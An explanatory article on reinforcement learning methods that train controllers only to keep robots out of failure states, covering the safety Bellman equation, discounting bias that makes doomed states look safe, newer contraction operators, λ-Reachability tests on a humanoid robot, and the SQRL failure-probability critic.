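# Reinforcement learning that avoids unsafe states, and why it usually leaves out task reward

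## What it means to avoid an unsafe set

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. Engineers usually train it with a reward, a number that goes up when the program does its task well. A warehouse robot, for example, might earn a point for every parcel it delivers. A smaller family of methods leaves the task out. The designers mark certain conditions as unacceptable, such as a car in collision or a walking robot on the floor, and train the program only to keep the system out of them for as long as it runs. Roboticists mostly use the trained program as a backup that takes over when another controller is about to cause an accident. The underlying question, which comes from control engineering, is which situations still allow the system to escape failure.

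### States, actions and return

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the system is in a state, a list of numbers that holds everything relevant to what can happen next. For a car, that might be its position, heading and speed. The controller picks an action, such as a steering angle, and the system moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Adding a reward at each step makes this a Markov decision process, the field's standard model. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024), a survey of the methods described here, starts from this model.

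Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 100 instead of growing without limit. Because the return is a sum, high rewards at some steps can offset a low reward at another, and because the expected return is an average over possible runs, many good runs can offset a bad one. When the bad event is a crash, it doesn't make much sense to let good steps or good runs offset it.

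### The failure set and the states that lead into it

The states that the system must never enter form the failure set. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give some examples: a self-driving car off the highway, a robotic prosthesis that forces a joint past its range of motion, a drone falling out of the sky. To compute with such a set, researchers describe it by a margin, a function g(s) that is negative when the state s is in the failure set and non-negative everywhere else. A common choice is the signed distance. Outside the failure set it is the distance to the nearest failure state, and inside it is minus the distance to the way out. The sign alone marks the set, but the size carries extra information, because it separates a near miss from a comfortable one. (Papers disagree about the sign, and several put failure at positive values. The formulas below all use the negative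 convention, so a higher number is always safer.)

A state can be outside the failure set and still be unsafe. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not yet hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. Such a state is doomed, because no policy can prevent failure any more. The safe set excludes both failure states and doomed states, leaving the states from which some policy can stay out of the failure set forever. Mathematicians call this set the viability kernel, which Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) define as the states from which at least one evolution of the system never fails.

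The safe set has a property called controlled invariance, which means that from every state in the set, at least one action leads to a state that is also in the set. Once the set has been found, which is the hard part, a controller can stay safe forever by choosing such an action at every step, without looking more than one step ahead.

Finding *some* set with this property is often easy. For a robot in a room where nothing else moves, all the collision-free positions at rest form such a set, since the robot can stay put. Hsu and colleagues remark that customers may return a robot that only stays put, because it doesn't do anything. The useful set is the largest one with this property, and I will call it the "safe set".

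### A point with brakes

In a small example, a point moves along a line with position p and speed v. The controller chooses an acceleration between −1 and 1 and must keep p between walls at −1 and 1. The failure set is everything beyond the walls. The natural margin, g = 1 − |p|, is the distance to the nearer wall and does not depend on v.

Suppose the point is between the walls and moving right, so v ≥ 0. Its best option is to brake at full strength. Its speed then falls by 1 per unit of time, so it stops after time v, having travelled a distance of v²/2. It is therefore in the safe set exactly when p + v²/2 ≤ 1. By symmetry, the condition for a point moving left is −p + v²/2 ≤ 1.

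At p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, the braking distance is 0.32, so the point can stop at 0.82, which leaves a margin of 0.18. This is the state's safety value, the lowest margin along the future trajectory under the policy that makes this minimum as high as possible. At p = 0.5 and v = 1.2, the braking distance is 0.72, so the point could not stop before 1.22, and the safety value is −0.22. Even under full braking, it crosses the wall after about 0.54 units of time, still moving at 0.66. Both states start with the same margin of 0.5, so a monitor that measured only position could not distinguish them.

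Doomed states are also common, making up a third of all combinations of a position between −1 and 1 and a velocity between −2 and 2.

The example also shows when a controller has to brake. At p = 0.5 and v = 1, the point is on the edge of the safe set, and full braking is the only action that keeps it in the set. Well inside the set, any acceleration is safe for the moment. A safety filter relies on this difference, overriding another controller's actions only when they would take the system out of the safe set.

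The safe set depends on the dynamics as well as on the walls. If the brakes were half as strong, the braking distance would be v² instead of v²/2, and the state with v = 0.8 would be doomed too, since 0.5 + 0.64 is more than 1. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a driving example with the same structure. A car is closing in on the one ahead. The closing speed varies, and so does the strongest acceleration available, which the weather affects. A safe policy exists for only some combinations of the two.

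### Three ways to pose the problem

In the avoid problem, the system only has to stay out of the failure set. In the reach-avoid problem, it must reach a target set without failing on the way. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the ordinary return and adds a separate cost for unsafe behaviour, whose expected total must stay within a budget.

| Problem | What the policy maximises | What counts as success | Is standing still a solution? |
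|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The lowest margin g(sₜ) over all future steps | The lowest margin is at least 0 | Yes, from any resting state outside the failure set |
| Reach-avoid | The smaller of two numbers, at the best moment T: the target margin l(s_T), which is non-negative inside the target, and the lowest g up to T | Both numbers are at least 0 | Only inside the target |
| CMDP | Expected return, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] | Expected total cost, E[Σ cₜ], is at most the budget B, and return is as high as possible | Usually allowed, but it earns little |

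The reach-avoid problem requires reaching a target without entering the unsafe set on the way. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) explains why its solutions are not the overlap between the states that can reach the target and the states that can stay safe. If the target lies behind the wall, the point with v = 0.8 is in the overlap but doesn't solve the problem, because it can reach the target or stay safe but not both. If the target is between 0.7 and 0.9, the doomed point with v = 1.2 is outside the overlap but does solve the problem, because it passes through the target before it hits the wall and the definition doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

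The CMDP is the conventional way to model safety in reinforcement learning, but it limits only expected cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 25 per episode, an episode being one run from start to finish. A policy incurs no cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. The mean is 10, well within the budget, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can also meet its budget in expectation while taking isolated unsafe actions.

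How much this matters depends on what the cost measures. In the locomotion tasks of *Safe on Average*, a unit of cost is one step above a speed limit, and a few of those may do no harm. But if the cost counts collisions, a policy that crashes once in a hundred runs still satisfies a budget of 0.01 collisions per run. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to CMDPs in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, for systems where a single failure is catastrophic. They require the system to stay out of the failure set with probability one.

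In theory, setting the budget to zero closes the gap, because costs are never negative and so can average zero only if the cost is zero in practically every run. *SB-TRPO* (2025) does this on the grounds that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and contrasts its approach with most earlier work, which uses positive budgets. Oh and colleagues treat the zero-budget problem as a limiting case, not a typical CMDP. The zero-budget problem still differs from the avoid problem in two ways. The policy still maximises return inside the constraint, and a yes-or-no cost gives the same score of zero to a policy that clears the wall by 0.18 and to one that barely clears it. In practice, many CMDP algorithms also put a penalty weight on the cost and adjust it during training. According to *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, this procedure does not guarantee that even the average cost stays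 within the budget when neural networks are used.

### From pursuit games to grids, and from grids to learning

The avoid problem is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. In the 1950s and 60s, Rufus Isaacs of the RAND Corporation studied games in which a pursuer chases an evader. He separated games with a yes-or-no outcome (does the pursuer catch the evader?) from games with a graded one (how close does the pursuer get?), and showed that any yes-or-no game can be recast as a graded one whose best strategies also win the original. The margin similarly lets an algorithm treat safety as a graded problem, in which it tries to raise the lowest margin the system reaches. Viability theory, the source of the term "viability kernel", supplied the idea of a set of states from which a system can respect a constraint indefinitely.

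Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control engineering, made these ideas computable. It starts from the failure set and works backwards in time, adding the states from which failure has become unavoidable. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, use the example of two aircraft. The failure set contains the states in which the aircraft are within five miles of each other, the minimum separation that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires. The method then finds the larger, "effective" unsafe set, which contains the states from which the aircraft can end up that close even with the best possible control.

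It also handles wind, modelling errors and other disturbances by treating them as an opponent that always makes the most harmful move. If a gust could accelerate the point with brakes toward the wall by up to 0.2, the point's guaranteed deceleration would fall from 1 to 0.8. Starting from p = 0.5 and v = 0.9, the point stops at about 0.91 in still air. Against the worst gust it would stop at about 1.006, just past the wall, so that starting state is no longer in the safe set.

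All this is hard to compute when the state has many variables. The standard solvers lay a grid over the state space and store a number for every cell. With 51 cells along each axis, the point with brakes needs 2,601 numbers, a system with four state variables needs 6.8 million, and one with six needs nearly 18 billion. One common model of a quadrotor drone has ten state variables and needs about 10¹⁷. Estimates of the practical limit are around five or six dimensions. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) counts anything above five as high, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues put the limit at about five, and Ganai and colleagues put it at six.

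Better hardware has not removed the exponential growth in computation as dimensions are added. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a graphics-card solver that handles a four-dimensional pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid with 31 cells per axis, fast enough to run inside a robot's control loop. At 51 cells per axis, a four-dimensional solve takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times the interval between updates for a controller running at 30 updates a second. Weekly and Bayen say of the exponential growth that "we only move the constants". Exact methods can solve some larger systems, such as a ten-dimensional quadrotor that Bansal and colleagues describe, which researchers solved by splitting it into smaller parts, but this works only when the dynamics can be separated.

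Reinforcement learning can replace the table of cells with a neural network and learn from the states the system visits instead of from every state. But it was developed to maximize sums of rewards, while safety depends on the smallest margin along a trajectory. Margins of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.1 add up to far more than three margins of 0.2, yet only the second trajectory is safe. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) connected the two fields with a recursion that carries the minimum through time. Ganai and colleagues list 18 state dimensions for that paper, and 112 for a 2022 method by Yu and colleagues that takes lidar readings as its state. These figures show the size of the problems people have attempted, but give little indication of how accurate the learned safe sets were. Neural networks also lack a grid solver's guarantee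 that its answer will approach the true one as the grid gets finer.

### What "no reward" means

These methods have no task reward, but the learner still needs a number to optimize, and that number comes from the failure set. People sometimes describe this as learning without reward, which is only half right.

So and colleagues write that they "only have a safety objective and no task objective", and they train with standard reinforcement learning algorithms, using the safety signal as the reward. The signal is 0 at every step until the system enters the failure set, when it becomes −1 and the episode ends. The total is 0 for a run that stays safe and −1 for a run that fails, so the safe set is exactly the set of states from which some policy achieves 0. The other common signal is the margin, which the learner receives at every step, so it can learn from near misses as well as crashes.

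The two signals rank policies differently. If the point with brakes starts at rest in the middle, a policy that holds it there and a policy that moves it back and forth between −0.9 and 0.9 both score 0, the maximum, under the 0-or-−1 signal. Under the margin signal, holding still scores 1 and moving back and forth scores 0.1. Neither signal depends on where the point was supposed to go.

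## Learning the worst future margin with the safety Bellman equation

The safety value depends on every margin the system will meet under the best possible policy. Dynamic programming, the technique behind most reinforcement learning, avoids handling all these margins at once by using a one-step rule that relates each state's value to the values of the states that can follow it. The safety rule takes a minimum where the usual rule takes a sum, which makes the values harder to learn.

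### From a minimum over time to a one-step rule

Take a single trajectory with margins g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on. The lowest of them is either the first one or the lowest of the rest:

min{g₀, g₁, g₂, …} = min{g₀, min{g₁, g₂, …}}

The inner minimum is the same quantity measured from the next state, s′. So under a fixed policy, the lowest margin from s onward is the smaller of g(s) and the lowest margin from s′ onward.

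Now let the controller choose its actions. Nothing it does at s can change g(s), because the system is already there. It can only influence s′, and a higher value at s′ never makes the minimum lower. The safest action is therefore the one that leads to the successor with the highest value:

V(s) = min{g(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

This is the safety Bellman equation, which assumes that each action has one definite outcome. When outcomes are random, the average of the minimum margin generally differs from the minimum of the average margins, so the learner needs a different quantity.

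In the ordinary equation for return, V(s) = maxₐ [r + γV(s′)], every reward along the way changes the total. In the safety equation only the worst moment counts, so the value stays constant along the safest trajectory until that moment has passed. For example, at p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, the point with brakes has a margin of 0.5 and a safety value of 0.18. By the time it has braked to p = 0.7, its speed is about 0.49 and its margin is 0.3, but its safety value remains 0.18 because it will still stop at 0.82.

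### Why repeated updates can settle on a wrong answer

Programs usually solve such equations by iteration. They start with a guess for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and use the results as the next guesses. This always works for the ordinary return. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most γd after one update, because the rewards are the same in both and the discount shrinks the rest by a factor of γ. An update with this property is called a contraction. The equation then has exactly one solution, and the iteration converges to it from any starting guess.

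The safety equation has no γ to shrink the error in a starting guess. Suppose the point with brakes is at rest in the middle, where its margin and true value are both 1, and the starting guess is −5 for every state. The update gives min{1, −5} = −5, however often the program repeats it.

Any constant below every margin solves the equation, so there is always a solution that marks every state as doomed. The true safety value is the highest solution. An exact solver can find it by starting from V = g and working downward. After k updates, it has the best achievable lowest margin over the next k steps, much as grid methods work backwards in time from the failure set. A neural network has more trouble because it starts from roughly random values and makes a small error in each update. Once an estimate in a safe region has fallen too low, the equation may not correct it.

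### Adding a discount factor

Fisac and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by mixing in some of the current margin at every step:

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

This update is a contraction. Suppose two sets of value guesses differ by at most d at every state. Their best successor values then also differ by at most d, and capping both at g(s) cannot increase the difference. Multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γd, and adding (1 − γ)g(s) to both leaves it unchanged.

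For the point at rest in the middle, the equation becomes V = (1 − γ) + γ min{1, V}, and its only solution is V = 1. With γ = 0.9, an initial guess of −5 rises to −4.4, then −3.86, and turns positive at the 18th update. With γ = 0.99, it turns positive at the 179th.

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues after each step. If the run ends, only the current margin counts; if it continues, the future counts too. Hsu and colleagues point out that ordinary discounting has the same structure, because r + γV(s′) equals (1 − γ)r + γ(r + V(s′)). The discounted safety value is then the expected lowest margin before a random stop. This is exact if the margin never rises. If the margin does rise, the formula gives a value at least as high as the true expectation, because it compares g(s) with an average over possible stopping times instead of with each outcome separately.

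Several of the researchers behind the 2019 equation had already worked on another way to discount a minimum. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) tests that version on pursuit games and on the double integrator, a point mass controlled through its acceleration. It is also a contraction, but according to Ganai and colleagues, the 2019 equation is a tighter contraction and so can converge faster.

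### Training a safety critic and a fallback policy

To choose actions, the program needs to score them. A safety critic Q(s, a) estimates the safety value of taking action a in state s and acting as safely as possible afterwards. A second network, the actor, picks the actions, and after training it serves as the fallback policy. A typical training loop goes like this:

1. The system acts, with some randomness so that it tries new things. The program stores each step (the state, action, margin and next state) in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience.
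2. The program draws a random batch of stored steps and computes a target for each one: y = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), Q̃(s′, π(s′))}. Here π(s′) is the action the actor would take next, and Q̃ is a slightly outdated copy of the critic, which keeps the targets from shifting with every update. If the run ended in failure at s, the target is g(s).
3. The critic's estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the target.
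4. The actor changes so that the critic scores its actions higher.
5. The outdated copy catches up a little, and the loop starts again.

Suppose the point is at p = 0.5 with v = 1.2. This state is doomed, but the critic wrongly scores it at 0.10. The copy scores the next state correctly, at −0.22. With γ = 0.99 the target is 0.005 − 0.218 = −0.213, and with α = 0.1 the estimate drops to about 0.07. If the target stays the same, three more visits bring it below zero.

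The stored steps can come from any policy, because the target depends on the action the fallback actor would take next, not the one the system actually took. A safety critic can therefore learn from runs in which another controller was performing a task. If there are only a few possible actions, the program doesn't need an actor. In the Q-learning version that Hsu and colleagues describe, the current critic picks the best next action and the outdated copy scores it.

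Fisac and colleagues checked Q-learning's results against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and policies for larger simulated systems. Ganai and colleagues describe two of the tests, a lunar lander and the 18-dimensional half-cheetah (a simulated two-legged runner). Both used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that improves the policy directly from complete runs and needs no replay buffer. The check was only possible for systems small enough to have such solutions, so it supports the equation more than it supports the 18-dimensional result.

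### Doomed states that look safe

The discount makes the equation solvable, but it also changes the solution. For example, every state in a chain might have a margin of 1 but lead unavoidably to a failure state with a margin of −1, where the system stays forever. The true safety value of every state in the chain is then −1.

The discounted value of the failure state is −1 too. One step before it, the value is (1 − γ) + γ × (−1) = 1 − 2γ. Two steps before, it is (1 − γ) + γ(1 − 2γ) = 1 − 2γ². In general, the value n steps before failure is 1 − 2γⁿ, which becomes positive once γⁿ falls below one half.

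| γ | Value 5 steps from failure | Value 50 steps from failure | First distance at which the doomed state looks safe | The same distance at 30 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.18 | 0.99 | 7 steps | 0.23 seconds |
| 0.99 | −0.90 | −0.21 | 69 steps | 2.3 seconds |
| 0.999 | −0.99 | −0.90 | 693 steps | 23 seconds |

The chain is a harsh test because its margin doesn't fall until the last step. A signed distance is easier because it usually shrinks on the way to a collision. At p = 0.5 and v = 1.2, where a collision is unavoidable, the true value is −0.22. With 50 steps to a unit of time, the discounted value is about −0.09 for γ = 0.99 but about 0.32 for γ = 0.9, which has the wrong sign even though the wall is only 27 steps away.

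The discounted value is never lower than the true safety value, because it lies between that value and the current margin, which is never the lower of the two. Discounting can therefore make a doomed state look safe but, at least in the exact solution, never the reverse. A safety method should err on the cautious side. The discounted equation for reach-avoid problems does, as Hsu and colleagues prove, because a run that stops early has not reached its target.

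The size of the margins also affects how far ahead the method can detect failure. If the chain has margin a and the failure state has margin −b, doomed states n steps from failure look safe once γⁿ falls below a/(a + b). With γ = 0.99 and a = 1, this happens 10 steps from a shallow failure of −0.1, but 239 steps from a failure of −10. A designer can therefore gain some foresight by giving failure a much more negative margin than it needs.

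### Raising γ during training

The usual remedy is to start with a low γ, which lets the critic find a rough answer quickly, and raise it towards 1 during training. The solution approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1.

Detecting failure from further away makes learning slower and less stable. In the chain, a doomed state n steps from failure looks safe once γⁿ is below one half, and the same number of updates is guaranteed to halve an error in the starting guess. A learner that can detect failure from 69 steps away therefore needs up to 69 updates to halve its errors, and extending that range to 693 steps makes learning ten times slower.

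Small errors also accumulate. Suppose the network's estimate for the resting point comes out 0.01 too low at every update. With γ = 0.9 the value settles at 0.9, which does no harm. With γ = 0.99 it settles at 0, so a state in the middle of the safe set appears to be on its edge. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) quotes a general bound for approximate dynamic programming in which the errors of the critic and the actor can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)². That factor is 100 with γ = 0.9 and 10,000 with γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, and errors usually grow less in practice, but the bound helps explain why people keep γ below 1. In the comparisons on humanoid robots described below, γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 for the discounted baseline and stays there.

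The equation is still widely used. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, a 2026 paper on emergency driving, builds on a discounted operator of this kind. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for the discount as Fisac and colleagues did. Several other groups tried to remove the trade-off in 2026.

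### Discounting the danger instead of mixing in the margin

The discounted value has the wrong sign in the chain because of the term (1 − γ)g(s), which keeps adding a bit of today's good margin. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, leave that term out and multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time. Multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign. For the avoid problem in discrete time, this gives

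V(s) = min{g(s), γ maxₐ V(s′)}

A doomed state n steps from failure now has the value −γⁿ, which is negative for every n. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their operator is a contraction and that its only solution is the discounted value function in the matching Hamilton-Jacobi equation. They prove this for reaching a target and say that the avoid version is analogous. In their numerical tests, the boundary between positive and negative values matched the one from a Hamilton-Jacobi solution.

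Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, go back to an ordinary sum. They use a running cost that is zero outside the set of interest and negative inside it. For avoidance, the learner collects 0 at every moment outside the failure set and a negative amount inside it, and maximises the discounted total, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do. The 0-or-−1 signal at the end of the previous section works the same way.

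The proof starts from the fact that a trajectory that never enters the set has a total of zero, so a negative total means that it entered. Conversely, the set is open (it doesn't include its own boundary), so a trajectory that enters can stay inside for at least a short while and collect a negative amount. Discounting multiplies these amounts by positive weights, so it doesn't change the sign of the total. Like the other Delft paper, this one proves the result for reaching and states that avoidance follows by replacing a minimum over actions with a maximum. In experiments on a classical benchmark, the learned values approached those of a numerical solver.

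Lee and colleagues object that the learned value differs from the original safety value because the contraction in this approach still comes from the discount. The size of the value does differ, but its sign is correct, and the sign determines whether a state is in the safe set.

However, both formulations lose the margin of safe states. If the system can stay safe forever, its discounted margins shrink towards zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly 0 over an infinite horizon. A point resting in the middle gets the same score as one resting just short of the wall. The signs are also harder to learn than to prove. With γ = 0.99, a state 400 steps from failure has a value of −0.018 in the El-Hajj version, which a network has to distinguish from 0. Still, a user who knows that every safe state should score 0 can treat anything noticeably below 0 as a warning, which isn't possible when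 a doomed state's score depends on its current margin.

### Looking further ahead in each update

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) keeps the margin but changes how far each update looks ahead. In the usual loop, the target uses the current margin and the critic's estimate at the next step. If that estimate is wrong, so is the target, and each update carries information about a failure back only one step. The opposite approach uses the lowest margin that occurred in the run, which gives accurate targets but requires complete runs.

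λ-Reachability mixes the two at random. For each stored state, the program draws a number of steps n, where each further step has probability λ, so the average look-ahead is 1/(1 − λ). It takes the lowest margin actually observed over those n steps. Then, with probability δⁿ, it also includes the critic's estimate for the state at the end of the stretch, and otherwise it ignores that estimate.

Chen and colleagues prove that this is a contraction whenever δ is below 1, and that the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value as λ approaches 1. Stability and accuracy therefore depend on different parameters. With λ = 0, every look-ahead is a single step, and the average target is the 2019 equation with δ in place of γ. With λ and δ both at 0.99, each update shrinks errors by half instead of by 1%.

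The bias gets smaller but doesn't go away. Solving the equation for the chain, with λ and δ at 0.99, shows that doomed states look safe when failure is at least 167 steps away, compared with 69 for the discounted equation. The next table compares the four equations on the same chain, with every parameter at 0.99 and a running cost of −1 per step in the failure state.

| Equation | Safe forever with margin 1 | Doomed, 100 steps from failure | Doomed, 400 steps from failure | Largest share of an error left after one update |
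|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | 1 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 99% |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | 0 | −0.37 | −0.018 | 99% |
| Solanki and colleagues | 0 | −37 | −1.8 | 99% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | −0.46 | 0.82 | 50% |

Of these newer methods, λ-Reachability also has the most demanding tests. Chen and colleagues simulated a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, walking on flat ground, walking over slopes and stairs, and avoiding moving obstacles. They trained a policy for the task, then trained critics to predict whether the robot would fall or get hit under that policy. The critics evaluate a given policy and don't produce a fallback policy, although Chen and colleagues suggest ways to build one from the same targets.

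Of the states doomed under this particular policy, the new critic called 0.2% safe on flat ground, and the discounted baseline called 49% safe. The figures were 6% and 60% both on rough ground and with obstacles. A critic that called every state unsafe would score 0% on this measure, so the error in the predicted margin matters too. The new critic's mean squared error was 0.09 on flat ground, compared with 1.04 for the baseline, but the difference was smaller with obstacles, at 0.13 compared with 0.18.

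Most of the gap between these numbers probably comes from short training with one-step updates, not from discounting. With λ = 0.95 and δ = 0.99, the exact solution for the chain cannot detect a failure 90 or more steps away, which is not much better than 69. Yet in the experiment, critics trained with these values classified only 0.4% of the doomed states on flat ground as safe. The average look-ahead changed much more, from one step to 20. All the critics trained for just 2,000 gradient steps, so one-step updates had little time to propagate information about a fall to the states before it. More training might have narrowed the gap.

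The researchers then tested the critics on data from a real G1 while they pushed it and threw balls at it. The new critic misclassified 20% of the doomed states as safe in the pushing test and 31% in the ball test, compared with 45% and 72% for the baseline. Its error rates in simulation were much lower, at 0.2% and 6%. In the pushing test, a shorter look-ahead with λ = 0.5 did slightly better, at 19%. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy body sensors make the distant future less predictable, so a critic that gives more weight to the near term does better. In the ball test, a motion-capture system tracked the balls, and their flight was smooth enough to predict.

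### Fixing the horizon instead

The trouble with repeated updates comes from the infinite time horizon. To check whether the system can stay safe for a fixed period, such as the next ten seconds, a program can start at the final time, where the value is the margin itself, and work backwards one time step at a time. This method has no starting guess, so it doesn't need a contraction to correct one. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses this method and needs no discount, though it keeps one as an option for problems with a target, where the discount encourages the system to reach the target sooner.

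Lee and colleagues also work backwards from a fixed end time, but they get a contraction as well. They use two step sizes, Δt for the clock and Δs for the movement of the system, and solve

V(s, t) = min{g(s), (1 − β)V(s, t + Δt) + β maxₐ V(s′, t)}, with β = Δt/(Δt + Δs)

where s′ is the state after moving for a time Δs. In the first term after the margin, the clock advances and the system stands still. In the second, the system moves and the clock stands still. Since β is below 1, each time slice has exactly one solution. With equal step sizes, β is one half and errors halve with every update.

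Lee and colleagues prove that the result approaches the true undiscounted value, for that horizon, as both step sizes go to zero. The neural version trains a separate set of weights for each time slice. Because a network can still rate a doomed state as safe, the program also simulates a trajectory from each training state and uses the lower of the equation's and the trajectory's estimates. They tested the method on a vertical drone, a 13-dimensional quadrotor and a 40-dimensional system of linked variables. It was competitive with methods that train a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation directly. On the vertical drone and the 40-dimensional system, it traced the boundary of the safe set more accurately and was less sensitive to the learning rate.

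Unlike the replay-buffer loop, the method needs a model of the dynamics. A fixed horizon also misses failures that occur beyond it. With a ten-second horizon, a state that leads unavoidably to failure in eleven seconds counts as safe. The designer can at least choose the horizon directly, in seconds.

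## Learning the probability of failure instead

The safety Bellman equation assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. On a real machine, wheels slip and the wind changes, so the same action can lead to different states. A critic trained on the worst margin can give a dangerous state a safe value, even with perfect training and no discount. In 2020, two research groups published methods that learn the probability of failure instead.

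### What averaging does to the worst margin

Suppose the current margin is 3, and the next state has a safety value of 3 or −1 with equal chance. A critic that learns from samples converges to the average of these two values, which is 1. Because 1 is positive, the current state looks safe, even though the system fails half the time. If the bad outcome had a value of −5 instead of −1, the average would be −1 and the state would look unsafe, although failure would be just as likely.

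Averaging can also make the program choose the wrong action. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example for programs that maximise the highest reward they receive, and it is easy to adapt to the lowest margin. In the adapted version, the current margin is 5. Option A leads to a margin of −1 or 11 with equal chance, and option B leads to 2 or 4 with equal chance. If the equation averages the next values and then takes the minimum, A scores min{5, 5} = 5 and B scores min{5, 3} = 3. The program therefore chooses A, which fails half the time, over B, which never fails. The true average of the lowest margin is 2 for A and 3 for B.

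Veviurko and colleagues fix their version by giving the critic an extra input, the most extreme value so far, so that it can compare each outcome with the past before averaging. This gives the correct average, but an average margin still does not establish safety. In the first example, the correct average is also 1.

Another option is to assume the worst possible disturbance, as reachability analysis does with wind. This works when the disturbance has a known limit. But noise is usually modeled with a bell curve, which has no limit, so a large enough gust is always possible and failure would count as unavoidable from nearly every state.

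### A recursion for the chance of failure

The alternative is to score each state and action by how likely failure is:

Q = c + (1 − c)γE[Q′]

Here c is 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 otherwise, Q′ is the score at the next step, and E is the average over what might happen next. A high score means danger, the opposite of a safety value. If the system has already failed, the score is 1 whatever happens next. Otherwise, the score is the average of the next scores, reduced by the discount.

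Averaging over next states is correct here because the overall chance of failure is the average of the chances from each possible next state, weighted by how likely that state is. If the next state is equally likely to be harmless or a failure, the chance of failure is one half, and with γ = 1 the score is also one half.

The recursion needs only a yes-or-no signal of failure, so nobody has to define a distance to failure, which can be difficult when failure means that a robot hand drops a cube. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning to be Safe* that it is hard to specify in advance which conditions lead to a fall, but easy to tell that a robot has fallen. Unlike a critic trained on margins, this critic has nothing to learn from until a failure occurs.

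Discounting understates the risk of distant failures here too. A failure that is sure to happen in n steps scores γⁿ, so with γ = 0.99, a system that will crash in 100 steps scores 0.37, the same as a system with a 37% chance of crashing immediately. If γ is again read as the chance that the run continues after each step, the score is the probability of failing before the run stops. This is never higher than the true probability of failure under the same policy, so any error again makes the policy look safer than it is.

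### SQRL: practising where falls are cheap

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), trains a robot in two phases. In the first, the robot practises an easier task somewhere failures do little harm, such as a simulator. In the second, it learns the real task while the safety critic restricts its actions.

During practice the program trains a task policy and a safety critic together. The critic's training data must include failures, but data from an early, unskilled policy would make it overestimate the risk, because even a safe action looks dangerous if unsafe ones follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent runs in which it has already screened the actions. The program also favors actions whose predicted probability of failure is just below the threshold, which gives the critic more data near the boundary between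 safe and unsafe.

In the second phase, the program samples several actions from the task policy, discards those that score above the threshold (0.1 by default) and picks from the rest. If none pass, it takes the one with the lowest score. A penalty also pushes the task policy towards actions that would pass, and the program adjusts the penalty's weight during training.

They tested SQRL on three kinds of simulated task:

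- A point had to reach a goal either by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way round. It fell in about 1% of cases while learning.
- A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second had to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time during learning, and an ordinary learner without the critic fell about three times as often. (Another version of this task raised the foot friction by 25%.)
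- A five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the ordinary learner was better at turning it.

On the bridge task, the threshold controlled the level of risk. At 0.05 the point went around the pits, and at 0.2 it took the bridge.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy the program tries in the second phase keeps its discounted probability of failure below the threshold. The proof assumes a perfect critic and practice data that cover everything the robot will meet. It also assumes that every state outside the failure set has an action that can lead to another such state. In a deterministic system, this means that no state outside the failure set is doomed, since the controller can always take one more safe step. This assumption fails in a third of the states of the point with brakes.

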